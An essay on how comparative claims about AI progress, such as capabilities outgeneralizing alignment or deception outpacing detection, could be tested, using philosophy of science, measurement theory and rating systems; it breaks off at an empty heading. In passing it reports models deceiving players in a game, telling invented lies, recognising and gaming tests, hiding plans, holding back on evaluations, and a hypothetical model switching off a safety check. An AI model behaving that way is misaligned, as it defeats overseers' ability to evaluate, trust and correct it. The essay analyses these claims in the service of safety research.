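# What could count against comparative and directional claims about AI progress

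## What comparative claims about AI say and what would count against them

A comparative claim is a claim that one quantity exceeds, outgrows, outlasts or precedes another. A directional claim gives the sign of a difference or change but not its size. Many of the claims that divide people in AI safety are both. Probably the best known comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote in 2022 that capabilities generalize further than alignment "once capabilities start to generalize far". His colleague Nate Soares made the same claim central to his pessimism about AI in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). Beren Millidge argued in 2024 that alignment probably generalizes further than capabilities. Steven Byrnes's review *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* presents the case for each side. A related worry is that deception becomes easier than detection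 as AI systems improve, so that people can no longer notice when a system misleads them.

None of these sentences contains a number, which is not a defect in itself. Anyone with a tape measure can check "Men are taller than women", because everybody knows what to measure, in what unit, and that the speaker means the average. With the claims about AI, it is unclear what to measure, in what unit, and whether the claim is about the average.

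### The terms

Capability is how well an AI system can do a task when it is trying to. Alignment is how far the system's aims and conduct match what its developers or users intend. A capable system can be misaligned. For example, a model may write excellent code but, during the same job, switch off a safety check that its user told it to leave alone. Generalization means keeping a trained property in situations unlike those in training. A distribution shift is the difference between the situations in which a system is trained and those in which it is used.

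Soares illustrates these with an invented company that trains an AI in video games and simulations. The AI learns to pursue objectives that its operators describe in English, and it also learns to let certain characters remove it from the game, as a rehearsal for being shut down. The skill and the willingness to be shut down could each survive or fail outside the games. Soares expects the skill to survive and the willingness to collapse. Alignment does sometimes carry over. OpenAI found that training a model to behave beneficially in a single domain improved its alignment in unrelated ones, but this result doesn't show whether capabilities would have generalized further across the same shift.

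Deception is leading someone to believe something false, and detection is finding out that it has happened. Both words cover several things that researchers measure separately. In *Hoodwinked* (2023), language models played a text game in which one player is a killer and the players discuss the murders before voting on whom to banish. The other players banished less advanced killers in 51% of games and more advanced killers in 36%. Both groups killed about equally often, and a similar share of their murders had an eyewitness (20% for the more advanced models and 21% for the less advanced), so the researchers attributed the difference to the discussion. In 19 of 24 pairwise comparisons, players who had not seen the murder were less likely to vote against the more advanced model.

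Detection here means that fellow players see through a story. In *Rift* (2026), it means telling lies from truthful answers by a model's internal activity. *Rift* found that residual rank, a measure of that activity, was higher for every lie that the models had invented than for the matching truthful answer. The lies were just as separable from the truth when a model was told to make its lie sound natural so that the user would never suspect. A lie could therefore fool every player and still be detectable from the model's internal activity. Anyone who claims that deception is becoming easier than detection has to specify which kind of detection they mean.

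### What a claim rules out

The usual test of whether a claim has content, which goes back to the philosopher Karl Popper, is whether it rules anything out. In *Science: Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1957) recalled wondering in 1919 why Einstein's theory of gravitation seemed so unlike the psychological theories of Freud and Adler. Einstein's theory implied that stars near the sun would appear slightly displaced, and astronomers could check this by photographing them during an eclipse and again at night. If the displacement had been absent, the theory would have failed. Popper could find no such risk in Freud's or Adler's theories. He imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who dies trying to save a child. Adler's followers could explain both men by feelings of inferiority. Popper concluded that "the more a theory forbids, the better it is."

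Testability in this sense comes in degrees. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, Popper held that the more informative a theory is, the less probable it is. A forecast of rain some time this month is more likely to come true than a forecast of 20 millimetres on Tuesday, because it excludes less. In the same way, "deception will gain on detection" is compatible with many more outcomes than "deception will gain at least ten points on detection by the end of 2027". Popper called it a soothsayer's trick to predict so vaguely that the prediction can hardly fail. His remedy was to agree beforehand on which observations would refute the theory. A claim's falsification condition is an observation that someone has named in advance as counting against it.

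Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) made much the same complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They argued that a theory of how AI training works is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it yields predictions only about future superintelligent systems. They added that Yudkowsky and Soares had responded to each new piece of evidence by saying that their theory had been compatible with it all along.

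Soares had raised this objection to his own view three years earlier. He said he would not count it against his view that language models learn to answer moral questions as well as other questions. He said that a better technical understanding of intelligence might change his mind, as might AI passing certain thresholds of capability without the abrupt change he predicts. But he did not specify the thresholds, saying only that he hoped to know them when he saw them, and he conceded that most of the advance evidence he expected was already available. The charge of unfalsifiability is therefore slightly too strong for this essay, because Soares did rule something out, but an opponent who had bet against him in 2022 would still not know at what point they had won.

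Falsifiability is a low bar. Anyone can make a bad idea falsifiable by attaching a date to it. In *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience*, the philosopher John Norton objects that defective proposals are easy to make falsifiable and then get undeserved credit for it. He suggests asking instead how strongly the evidence supports or opposes a proposal, which is a matter of degree. Counting against a claim is therefore broader than refuting it. An observation counts against a claim when one would expect it more if the claim were false than if it were true, and several weak observations of this kind can add up.

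### When the test takes the blame

The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that scientists can derive even a precise prediction from a hypothesis only with further assumptions, for instance about their instruments. A failed prediction therefore shows that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but not which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives two cases from astronomy. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and dropped the assumption that there were only seven planets. Adams and Leverrier calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Astronomers also postulated a planet, Vulcan, to explain an anomaly in Mercury's orbit, but this failed. Einstein's general relativity later explained the anomaly.

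The assumptions a test relies on besides the hypothesis itself are called auxiliary assumptions, and tests of AI systems rely on many. Suppose a model's alignment score holds up as well as its capability score on unfamiliar tasks. This seems to count against Yudkowsky and Soares's view. A defender can reply that the alignment benchmark (a standard set of test questions or tasks) does not measure alignment, that the model recognized the test and changed its behavior, or that the tasks were not unfamiliar enough. Each reply attributes the result to a false auxiliary assumption, and each could be correct.

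The worry about benchmarks has good support. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks for construct validity, which is whether a benchmark measures what it is supposed to measure. About 78% of the benchmark articles defined what they were trying to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. This was often true of alignment benchmarks, because people define notions such as harmlessness in different ways. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

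Capability scores can also be misleading. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam taken without a calculator. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good result would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers. Researchers nevertheless tend to report benchmark results as if they were capabilities, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026).

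Models also may not behave in use as they do in tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites experiments in which models distinguished testing from deployment, and others in which they gamed tests and learned to obscure their plans to do so. This weakens evidence about alignment in particular, since a model that can detect that it is being tested can easily look well behaved. Tests can also understate capability if a model holds back.

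A claim that compares A with B depends on more auxiliary assumptions than a claim about one quantity, because testing it requires assumptions about how to measure A, how to measure B, and how to compare them. A determined defender therefore has many ways to explain away a bad result. To separate a fair excuse from an evasion, whoever blames an assumption should say what else must then be true and check it, as astronomers did when they searched for Neptune, which they found, and Vulcan, which they didn't. For example, if a model scored well on alignment only because it recognized the test, its score should fall when evaluators disguise the test as ordinary work. If the score stays the same, the excuse has failed.

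### Four readings of one comparison

Even with perfect instruments, people could disagree about what they should show, because "further", "faster" and "easier" can each be read in more than one way. Let A(t) and B(t) be the scores of two quantities in model generation t.

| Reading | What it means for A to be ahead | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Level | A(t) > B(t) | B scores as high as A, or higher, in the generation in question |
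| Gain | A rose more than B between two generations | B rose as much as A, or more, over the same period |
| Reach | A survives a larger distribution shift than B | B still holds under a shift at which A has broken down |
| Order of arrival | A passes its threshold before B passes its own | B passes its threshold while A has yet to pass |

The level reading compares two quantities at a single time, so one good measurement of each can count against it. The gain reading compares how much each quantity has changed, so testing it requires measurements at two dates, and it doesn't imply anything about which is ahead. A runner who is half a lap behind may still be the fastest on the track, so showing that she is behind doesn't contradict the claim that she is the fastest.

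To test how far capabilities and alignment generalize, researchers need a series of situations increasingly different from training, and a rule for deciding when either property has broken down. They must also check that both properties were present in the first place. If training never produced a willingness to be shut down, only behaviour that looked like it in the training games, then there was no alignment that could fail to generalize. Soares writes both that alignment will fail to generalize and that the leap in capabilities will reveal it to have been shallow. Both descriptions lead to the same bad outcome, but an experimenter would test the first by checking whether alignment fades outside training, and the second by checking whether it was ever there.

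Which quantity arrives first depends on the threshold set for each. The thresholds need not be equal or even on the same scale, so this reading is convenient for comparing quantities as different as skill and honesty. Its drawback is that no score can decisively support or undermine the claim until one of the quantities has passed its threshold.

In the claim about capabilities and alignment, "further" most naturally means reach, since Yudkowsky and Soares are talking about what survives outside the training distribution. "Deception becomes easier than detection" is harder to classify. Taken literally, it concerns a level at some later date, when detection will have lost any lead it has today. But people often support it with evidence about gain.

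In the game in *Hoodwinked*, the less advanced models escaped banishment as killers in 49% of games and the more advanced models in 64%. This 15-point rise supports the claim that, in that game and with the models of 2023, deception improved more than the other players' ability to see through it. Between the two groups, deception also became easier than detection if "easier" means that the killer escapes more than half the time. But that threshold, which the first claim does not depend on, is arbitrary, because in a game with several players a killer would often escape a purely random vote.

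### A worked example

The readings are easier to tell apart in an invented case. Suppose evaluators give each generation of models two scores from 0 to 100, one for how well overseers detect the models' lies and one for how well the models deceive.

| | Older generation | Newer generation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 70 | 75 | 5 |
| Deception | 50 | 65 | 15 |
| Lead of detection | 20 | 10 | |

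The claim that deception is ahead of detection can refer to level or to gain. If "ahead" means a higher level, the data refute the claim, because detection leads in both generations. But deception gained more, by 15 points to 5, so the claim is true of gains. One commentator could therefore cite the table accurately to argue that oversight is working, and another to argue that it is failing.

Which capability arrived first depends on the thresholds. If the threshold is 60 for both, detection came first, because it had passed 60 by the older generation and deception passed it only in the newer one. But someone might reasonably hold that a deception score of 60 is enough to fool a busy reviewer, whereas nobody should rely on a detector that scores below 90. By those thresholds, only deception has arrived. The table contains no information about reach, because the evaluators did not vary how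 far the tests departed from training.

If each score kept rising at its current pace, both would reach 80 in the third generation, and deception would lead by 95 to 85 in the fourth. If detection still led in the fourth generation, that would count against the prediction. Deception could not keep rising at that pace, though, because it would reach 110 in the fifth generation on a scale that stops at 100. Whether the 5 points from 70 to 75 are worth as much as 5 points lower down depends on what kind of scale the scores form.

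Noise makes a difference in gains harder to establish than a lead of the same size. Suppose that each of the four scores has an independent standard error of 3 points. Detection's lead in the newer generation is a difference between two scores, so its standard error is √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2. The difference between the two gains uses all four scores, so its standard error is √(4 × 3²) = 6. Both differences are 10 points, which puts the lead about 2.4 standard errors from zero and the difference in gains about 1.7. The same 10 points are therefore weaker evidence of a trend than of a lead. Few benchmark articles use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, so readers often cannot make this calculation for real scores.

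### What a testable version has to state

Evidence can count against a comparative claim only if its author chooses one of the four readings and settles six other things.

- The two quantities, with a test for each. Detection by other players in a game and detection from a model's internal activity would be separate entries.
- The systems covered. Byrnes traces part of the quarrel over generalization to different assumptions about how autonomously an AI works and how closely people supervise it. Yudkowsky's sentence and Millidge's might each be true of different systems.
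- The scale on which the difference counts, such as percentage points or ratios.
- The baseline from which each quantity is measured, such as chance, human performance or an earlier model.
- The margin, meaning the smallest difference to which the claim commits its author. It should be larger than the noise.
- The date by which the claim is to hold, or the condition under which it does. "Once capabilities start to generalize far" is a condition, and it needs its own test of whether AI systems have met it.

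When a broad claim about AI is narrowed so that it can be settled, the narrow version may turn out false without refuting the broad one. Its author can always object that the broad claim was the point. That objection is fair only if the author can offer another narrow version that would be a better test.

A fully specified version of the claim about deception might be: "Among the models that three named developers release during 2027, the share of lies that human judges believe will exceed the share that a specified detector catches by at least ten percentage points, after subtracting from each share what guessing would yield." A smaller difference at the end of that year, or a difference in the detector's favor, would count against the claim.

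## When two quantities can be compared

Whether deception really improved more than detection in the invented scores depends on how much a point near 50 is worth compared with a point near 70, which the scores don't show. Temperature scales have the same problem. We can't call a 20°C day twice as warm as a 10°C day, because the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50.

### Scale types and meaningful statements

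Measurement theory sorts scales by how much one can change the numbers without changing what they represent. *Discourse on measurement* (Pedersen, Kellen and colleagues, 2025) uses a set of rods as an example. A rod that is twice as long as another in inches is also twice as long in centimetres, so length has a ratio scale, on which only the unit is arbitrary. The rods' dates of manufacture have an interval scale, because both the unit and the starting year are conventions. If an inspector only ranks the rods by how warm they feel, the scale is ordinal, and any numbers in the right order will do.

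| Scale type | Permitted change of the numbers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | None | Counts, relative frequencies |
| Ratio | Multiply by a positive constant | Length, mass, duration |
| Interval | Multiply by a positive constant, then add any constant | Calendar date, temperature in °C |
| Ordinal | Any change that keeps the order | Letter grades, triage rank |

A statement about measurements is meaningful, in the technical sense, if no permitted change of scale affects whether it is true. "Diamond is a hundred times harder than gold" fails this test because it may be true on one hardness scale (Knoop's) and is false on another (Mohs's). "The patient's temperature is 2% higher than yesterday" also fails, but "the patient's temperature is higher than yesterday" passes.

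The hardest cases are those where a score stands in for something else. Pedersen and colleagues describe a memory experiment in which people study a list of words under a high-learning or low-learning regimen, then try to recall it after a short or a long interval. Over the longer interval, the recall rate falls by 0.16 in the high-learning group and by 0.30 in the low-learning group. Recall rates are relative frequencies, which have an absolute scale, so it is meaningful to say that the recall rate fell faster after low learning. But psychologists use recall rates to study the strength of memories, and they have little reason to assume more than that stronger memories produce more recall. On that assumption alone, it is not meaningful to say that memory strength fell faster after low learning.

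Suppose the two falls in recall above were from 0.91 to 0.75 in one group and from 0.65 to 0.35 in the other. In log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, both falls are about 1.2. If memory strength behaves like log-odds, the two groups forgot at the same speed. Repeating the experiment could confirm the recall rates but would not show how they relate to memory strength.

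Benchmark scores for AI systems raise the same problem as recall rates. It is meaningful to say that the success rate fell by more points than the rate of good conduct. But concluding that capability fell by more than alignment requires an argument about how those rates are connected to capability and alignment. Some statisticians deny that scale types restrict what anyone may calculate, arguing that calculations don't depend on where the numbers came from. They may be right about calculation, but a conclusion about capability and alignment would still need that argument.

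### What each form of claim needs

Economists ran into this problem when comparing the welfare of different people. Social choice theorists, who study how to combine individuals' preferences or welfare into one overall ranking, classify measures of welfare by the type of scale used for each person and by whether a change to one person's scale forces the same change on everyone else's. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, set out which comparisons each combination preserves. If each person has a separate ordinal scale, one can say that Ann is better off than she was, but not that she is better off than Bob. If any change must apply to both scales alike, Ann's and Bob's levels of welfare can be compared.

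Unit comparability, an intermediate case listed by Hedden and Nebel (2024) in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, matters a great deal for claims about progress. In this case, the scales share a unit but each has its own zero. For example, if two climbers carry altimeters that both read in feet but that nobody has set to the same ground level, we can tell from the readings who ascended further but not who is higher up.

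| Form of claim | The least it needs | Counterpart for welfare |
|---|---|---|
| A rose while B fell | An order on each scale | Ordinal scales, no comparability |
| A exceeds B | One ordering that covers both | Ordinal scales, full comparability |
| A gained more than B | A shared unit | Interval scales, unit comparability |
| A grew by a larger percentage than B | A ratio scale for each, with no shared unit | Ratio scales, no comparability |
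| A survives a larger shift than B | One ordering of the shifts, and a threshold for each quantity | None |

The third and fourth rows follow from algebra. If A becomes *kA* + *b* and B becomes *kB* + *c*, both gains are multiplied by the same *k*, so the larger gain stays larger. If A becomes *kA* and B becomes *mB*, neither percentage gain changes, because *k* and *m* cancel. A farmer can therefore say that her wheat harvest grew by a larger percentage than her flock, even though wheat and sheep have no common unit.

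Measuring each quantity better on its own does little to make the two comparable. The economist Kenneth Arrow had shown that without comparisons between people, and given some mild conditions, the only possible overall ranking is one that follows a single person and ignores the rest. Amartya Sen showed that this result still holds when interval scales replace ordinal ones. Blackorby and Bossert prove why: changing an interval scale's unit and zero can turn any two readings into any other two in the same order. The same reasoning applies to before-and-after tests of AI. If alignment is measured once before a shift and once after it, on its own interval scale, rescaling can make its fall as large or as small as one likes relative to the fall in capability.

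If A starts below B and finishes above it, A gained more on every scale that keeps their common order, so this comparison requires less than the table suggests. In the invented scores, detection was ahead both times, so deception's larger gain depends on the scale. If deception had overtaken detection, it would have gained more on every scale that keeps the order.

The comparison in the last row of the table doesn't depend on units, which makes it attractive for claims about generalization. An increasing transformation of the scores also transforms the threshold, so the same scores still pass it. But the shifts must also be ordered by size. Tests can be ordered by how much longer their tasks are than those in training, but it is hard to say whether a new language is a larger shift than a dishonest user.

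### One shift, two answers

Suppose researchers test a model on familiar tasks and then again under one distribution shift. Its task success rate falls from 50% to 40%. Its good conduct rate, the share of tasks in which it does nothing its users would object to, falls from 98% to 94%.

| Measure | Task success | Good conduct | What held up better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in percentage points | 10 | 4 | Alignment |
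| Fall as a share of the starting rate | 20% | 4.1% | Alignment |
| Growth of failures | 1.2-fold (50 to 60 per hundred) | 3-fold (2 to 6 per hundred) | Capability |
| Fall in log-odds | 0.41 | 1.14 | Capability |

In log-odds, task success falls from ln(50/50) = 0 to ln(40/60) = −0.41, and good conduct falls from ln(98/2) = 3.89 to ln(94/6) = 2.75. The two drops are hard to compare partly because the quantities start at different levels. Log-odds stretch the scale near 0% and 100%, so the four percentage points that good conduct lost near the top count for more than the ten that task success lost in the middle.

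The second and third rows both compare percentage changes, a kind of comparison that seemed to need no shared unit. Their results conflict because one row counts successes and the other counts failures. Anyone who says that alignment eroded by a larger percentage therefore has to specify whether they are counting successes or failures.

More data would make the disagreement harder to dismiss as noise. With 1,000 tests behind each of the four rates, the difference between the two falls is about 2.5 standard errors from zero in alignment's favour when measured in percentage points, but about 2.6 standard errors from zero in capability's favour when measured in log-odds. Two research groups could each publish a statistically significant result from the same data and reach opposite conclusions.

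Which property counts as having survived the shift also depends on the thresholds chosen. Alignment survived and capability broke down with thresholds of 45% for task success and 90% for good conduct, but the result was reversed with thresholds of 35% and 95%.

### Differences that rescaling removes

Statisticians call a difference between differences an interaction. In the example, the interaction is the difference between the shift's effect on task success and its effect on good conduct. Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of Interaction*, call an interaction removable if some transformation of the outcome scale makes it disappear. The interaction in the example is removable, because raising each failure rate to the power of 0.66 makes the two falls almost exactly equal.

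In *On interpretation of interactions*, the psychologist Geoffrey Loftus (1978) imagined a memory experiment with two conditions, each tested after 5 and 20 seconds. People give fewer correct answers in the second condition, and their scores also drop more over time there. Researchers would typically conclude that memory is better in the first condition, that it declines with time, and that forgetting is faster in the second condition. The first two conclusions follow if better memory always produces more correct answers. The third depends on the exact curve relating memory to correct answers. Loftus drew four such curves. With a straight line and with one curve that flattens toward the top, forgetting was faster in the second condition. With a second flattening curve the two rates were equal, and with a third, forgetting was slower in the second condition.

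The example of the shift has the same shape as Loftus's data, with good conduct as the higher line that drops less. Loftus showed that if all we know is that more of the underlying quality means a higher score, only crossover interactions support a conclusion. In a crossover interaction, the order of the results in one condition differs from the order in the other. This happens if one quantity overtakes the other, or if one rises while the other falls. Šimkovic and Träuble (2021) explain in *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* that the crossing is a fact about order, which an increasing transformation doesn't change.

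In medicine, a treatment's effect can reverse from one group to another. Berrington de González and Cox cite a British study of one type of hormone-replacement therapy and cancer of the womb lining. Among women of normal weight, those who had used the therapy had 1.54 times the risk of those who had never used it. Among obese women, those who had used it had 0.67 times the risk. No choice of scale can make these opposite effects the same.

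A researcher can conclude more if they know that scores flatten out as the underlying quality improves, as they often do near a ceiling. A point lost near the top then reflects a larger loss of quality than a point lost lower down. If good conduct had fallen from 98% to 84% while task success fell from 50% to 40%, alignment would have lost more points, and each point would have reflected a larger loss of quality, so alignment would have declined more on any flattening curve. Under Loftus's classification, a larger fall from a higher score is therefore good evidence that the higher quantity held up worse, whereas a smaller fall from a higher score, as in the original example, is ambiguous.

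Experiments with at least three rows and three columns of results also help, because rescaling may be unable to remove an interaction even if no lines cross. Suppose that some increasing transformation makes every result the sum of a row effect and a column effect, with rows *p*, *q*, *r* and columns *a*, *b*, *c*. If cell *rb* exceeds *qc*, and *qa* exceeds *pb*, then adding the two inequalities and cancelling *b* and *q* shows that *ra* must exceed *pc*. In one of Loftus's tables, *rb* is 0.70 and *qc* is 0.65, while *qa* is 0.45 and *pb* is 0.35, so *ra* should exceed *pc*. But *ra* is 0.50 and *pc* is 0.55, so no increasing transformation can make the effects additive. Researchers who tested three kinds of behaviour under three shifts could apply the same check if all the scores shared one ordering.

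Psychologists have been slow to absorb Loftus's argument. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) returned to it 33 years later in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, with examples of how it prevents wrong conclusions about forgetting and aging. Pedersen and colleagues report that most researchers still don't know of it. Rohrer and Arslan point out in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions* that outcomes with only two values, and scales with a floor or a ceiling, are especially prone to the problem. Many AI benchmarks have both features.

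Interactions without a crossover can also matter. Berrington de González and Cox warn that crossovers are relatively rare, so anyone who accepted only those would overlook interesting and important interactions. The choice of scale also does not always change the result. Šimkovic and Träuble describe a reanalysis of 47 experiments that compared how long infants looked at two displays. On the raw times, 15 experiments showed a significant difference. On the logarithms of the times, five more did and one no longer did, so the result stayed the same in 41 of the 47.

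### When the metric makes progress look sudden

A version of this problem arose in the debate over emergent abilities, which smaller models lack and which seem to appear abruptly once models pass a certain size. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that the abruptness might be a product of the metric. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes their argument as saying that accuracy and exact match jump sharply, while the probability a model assigns to each piece of the right answer rises smoothly.

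Suppose an answer consists of ten symbols, a model gets each one right with probability *p* independently of the others, and the answer counts as correct only if all ten are right. The score is then *p*¹⁰. As *p* rises in equal steps from 0.5 to 0.9, the score goes from 0.1% to 0.6%, 2.8%, 10.7% and 34.9%. On a chart, the score looks almost flat and then rises sharply, even though *p* rises steadily. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a related mechanism, in which a benchmark measures only how often a hidden, smoothly improving quantity exceeds a threshold.

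Later work still found some evidence of sudden progress. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested the explanation on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions, MMLU and C-Eval. It scored models at successive stages of training by accuracy and by two continuous measures: the probability they gave to the correct choice, and the Brier score, which is the squared error of their predicted probabilities. On all three measures, performance began to improve only after the models' pre-training loss (their error in predicting text) had dropped below a certain point. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) concludes that whether emergence is a mirage depends on the task and on how the model's learning progresses.

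*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps on a pass-or-fail metric but improves steadily on a finer one. "Performance stayed at chance until the loss reached this point, and then rose" is a claim about order, and a truly flat stretch stays flat under any increasing transformation of the same score. "Performance shot up" needs an interval scale, because it is a claim about relative sizes. The ten-symbol example is also about relative sizes, since 0.1% and 0.6% look equal only on a chart that runs to 100%.

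Comparative claims can mislead when the two quantities are scored with different kinds of metrics. If evaluators score capability by exact match and alignment by a graded rating, capability will tend to appear to improve suddenly and alignment gradually, even if both are improving at the same steady pace. A chart of these scores would seem to support the view that capabilities jump ahead while alignment improves slowly.

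### Capability and alignment as bundles

So far each quantity has had a single score, but capability includes writing code, planning and persuading, and alignment includes honesty, obedience to shutdown orders and restraint in using access. Hedden and Nebel call such concepts multidimensional. Their example is democracy, which depends on elections, turnout, civil liberties and judicial independence. They ask how anyone can combine the dimensions into an overall ranking when some may have a ratio scale and others only an order.

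A theorem by the economist Anna Khmelnitskaya suggests that it can't be done. Suppose that the dimensions fall into at least two groups, and that nobody can compare a dimension in one group with a dimension in another. One would like a rule that

- produces a complete and consistent ranking from any set of scores, looking at nothing but the scores of the things it ranks;
- puts one thing above another if it scores higher on every dimension;
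- doesn't change its verdict because of arbitrarily small differences;
- gives the same ranking after any permitted change of scale;
- takes account of more than one group.

Khmelnitskaya proved that no rule does all of this for the usual ordinal, interval and ratio scales. If a rule satisfies the other conditions, one group of dimensions determines every comparison and the rest have no effect. Taken at face value, this would mean there is no such thing as overall capability or overall alignment when their dimensions differ in this way.

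Hedden and Nebel avoid this result by rejecting the condition about changes of scale. If all the numbers for a set of boxes double, either the boxes are twice as large or the person measuring them has switched from inches to half inches. The numbers alone don't show which of these happened. A ranking should survive a switch of units, but that doesn't mean it should survive a real change in the things it ranks. Once the rule operates on quantities with their units attached, such as 5 kilograms instead of 5, many overall rankings become possible. For instance, one could pick a reference amount on each dimension and add up how many reference amounts each thing has.

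This removes the proof of impossibility, but Hedden and Nebel deliberately don't say which weights are right. Suppose that under a shift, coding falls from 80% to 74% and planning from 60% to 50%, while honesty falls from 90% to 88% and compliance with shutdown from 99% to 90%. With equal weights, capability loses 8 points on average and alignment loses 5.5. But if coding gets 80% of the weight within capability, and compliance with shutdown gets 80% within alignment, capability loses 6.8 points and alignment loses 7.6. The change in weights reverses the order, even though both calculations use percentage points.

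A cautious evaluator could refuse to rank the two unless the ranking were the same on every dimension. Hedden and Nebel mention such a rule, which places one thing above another only if it does at least as well on all dimensions, but they prefer rankings without gaps. Gaps are less of a drawback for testing claims. If every dimension of alignment fell by less than every dimension of capability, no choice of weights could reverse the result in percentage points. In the example, the largest fall in alignment is 9 points and the smallest in capability is 6, so the evaluator would report no overall ranking.

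The two bundles may also not be comparable at all. Hedden and Nebel think it makes no sense to compare how courageous a person is with how honest that person is. Ordinary speech is more permissive, and they note that the linguist Alan Bale takes sentences such as "Esme is more beautiful than Einstein is intelligent" at face value and proposes a universal scale behind them. Researchers can likewise construct common scales for AI systems, such as Elo ratings, but they then have to defend the scale they construct.

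### Letting the purpose choose the scale

A practical person may object that this is too subtle. People compare capability and alignment to make decisions, and the decision determines what to count. If every failure does harm, the number of failures is the relevant measure.

A study of lung cancer discussed by Berrington de González and Cox illustrates this reply. It compared people exposed to smoking, asbestos, both or neither. Taking the risk of those exposed to neither as 1, the risk was 21.7 for smokers, 10.2 for those exposed to asbestos and 43.1 for those exposed to both. Smoking therefore multiplied the risk about 22-fold without asbestos but only about 4-fold with it. It added 20.7 to the risk without asbestos and 32.9 with it, but the difference between these increases was not statistically significant. Nothing known about the biology of cancer favoured either scale. But the researchers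 wanted to know whether people exposed to asbestos needed special help to give up smoking, which depends on the number of extra cancers smoking causes. On that scale, the data were consistent with smoking adding the same risk in both groups, so they gave no reason for a special program.

By the same reasoning, the shift leads to ten more failed tasks per hundred and four more instances of bad conduct. That seems to favour alignment, as long as one instance of bad conduct does no more harm than one failed task. If it does 2.5 times as much harm, the two losses are equal, and beyond that the loss of alignment is worse. The purpose therefore supplies a common unit, harm, but someone still has to estimate how much harm bad conduct does relative to a failed task. Failures also differ among themselves. *Ordinal data* (2025) uses illness as an example. A death is worse than a heart attack, but that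 ranking doesn't show whether it is worse than five heart attacks or fifty. Counting a rude reply and a deleted database as one failure each assumes that they are equally bad.

The right scale also depends on the purpose. A company that investigates every instance of bad conduct will need three times as many investigators after the shift, so the threefold growth is the right figure for its staffing plan. For an insurer that pays a fixed sum per instance, the right figure is the four extra instances.

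The reply works less well for the claim that started the debate. When Soares says that capabilities generalize further than alignment, he is describing what training produces inside a system, and how much damage failures do has no bearing on whether he is right. Such a claim needs a theory of how the underlying property produces the score, which is what Loftus asked of psychologists. Without one, we can only check whether the result is robust, meaning that every defensible scale gives the same answer.

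How demanding that is depends on which scales count as defensible. If task success still falls from 50% to 40% and good conduct still starts at 98%, the comparison depends on the rate of good conduct after the shift. If that rate is above 97.6%, alignment held up better on all four measures in the table above. If it is below 78.4%, capability held up better on all four. Anywhere in between, the measures disagree. If every increasing transformation of the percentages is allowed, there is disagreement about every result in which good conduct falls but stays above 40%. That is too strict for most purposes, because it includes transformations that nobody would defend, such as the 0.66th power of a failure rate. Berrington de González and Cox similarly would rather keep an interaction than remove it with a scale that nobody can interpret. But a short list of scales can also be abused, since whoever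 draws it up after seeing the results can leave out the scale that disagrees. The falsification condition should therefore include the list, along with the margin and the date.

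## How common scales are built for AI systems

### Contests

The simplest way to put two opposing skills on one scale is to let them compete. The physicist Arpad Elo devised a rating system for chess that needs only a record of who played whom and who won. If A's rating is *d* points above B's, and we ignore draws, A's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

The formula uses only the difference between the ratings. A lead of 400 points gives a chance of winning of 1/(1 + 10^(−1)) = 1/1.1, or about 91%. Each further 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten.

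| Lead in points | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

After each game, the organizers add *K* × (result − expected result) to each player's rating, where a win counts as 1, a loss as 0, and *K* controls how fast ratings move. If *K* is 20, a favourite with a 400-point lead gains about 2 points for winning and loses about 18 for losing. Ratings form an interval scale, so we can say that one player gained more points than another, but not that one player's rating is twice another's.

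The relative ratings of two sides depend on the rules of the contest. Football players score roughly three quarters of their penalties, so if we rated penalty takers against goalkeepers, the average taker would be about 190 points ahead. If the penalty spot were moved back until only a quarter of the shots went in, the average taker would be about 190 points behind, even though no player's skill had changed. Similarly, whether AI models that lie are rated above the models that try to catch them depends on how many questions the catchers may ask.

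Comparisons of gains are more reliable, as long as the rules stay the same. Suppose the next generation of takers scores 80% against the next generation of keepers. The takers' lead has grown from 191 points to 241, so they have gained 50 points more than the keepers. Finding out how much each side gained requires testing one side's new generation against the other side's old one. If the new takers score 85% against the old keepers, their lead over them is 301 points. The takers have therefore gained 110 points (301 minus 191) and the keepers 60 (301 minus 241).

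These numbers also imply that the old takers should score 68% against the new keepers. If they score 50% instead, a single rating per side doesn't describe what happened. Footballers retire, but evaluators can keep an old AI model and run it again, so they can check all four pairings. Single ratings also fail if A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, because no three numbers can reproduce that pattern. If one side wins every game, evaluators can tell that its lead is large but not how large.

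### Benchmarks as opponents

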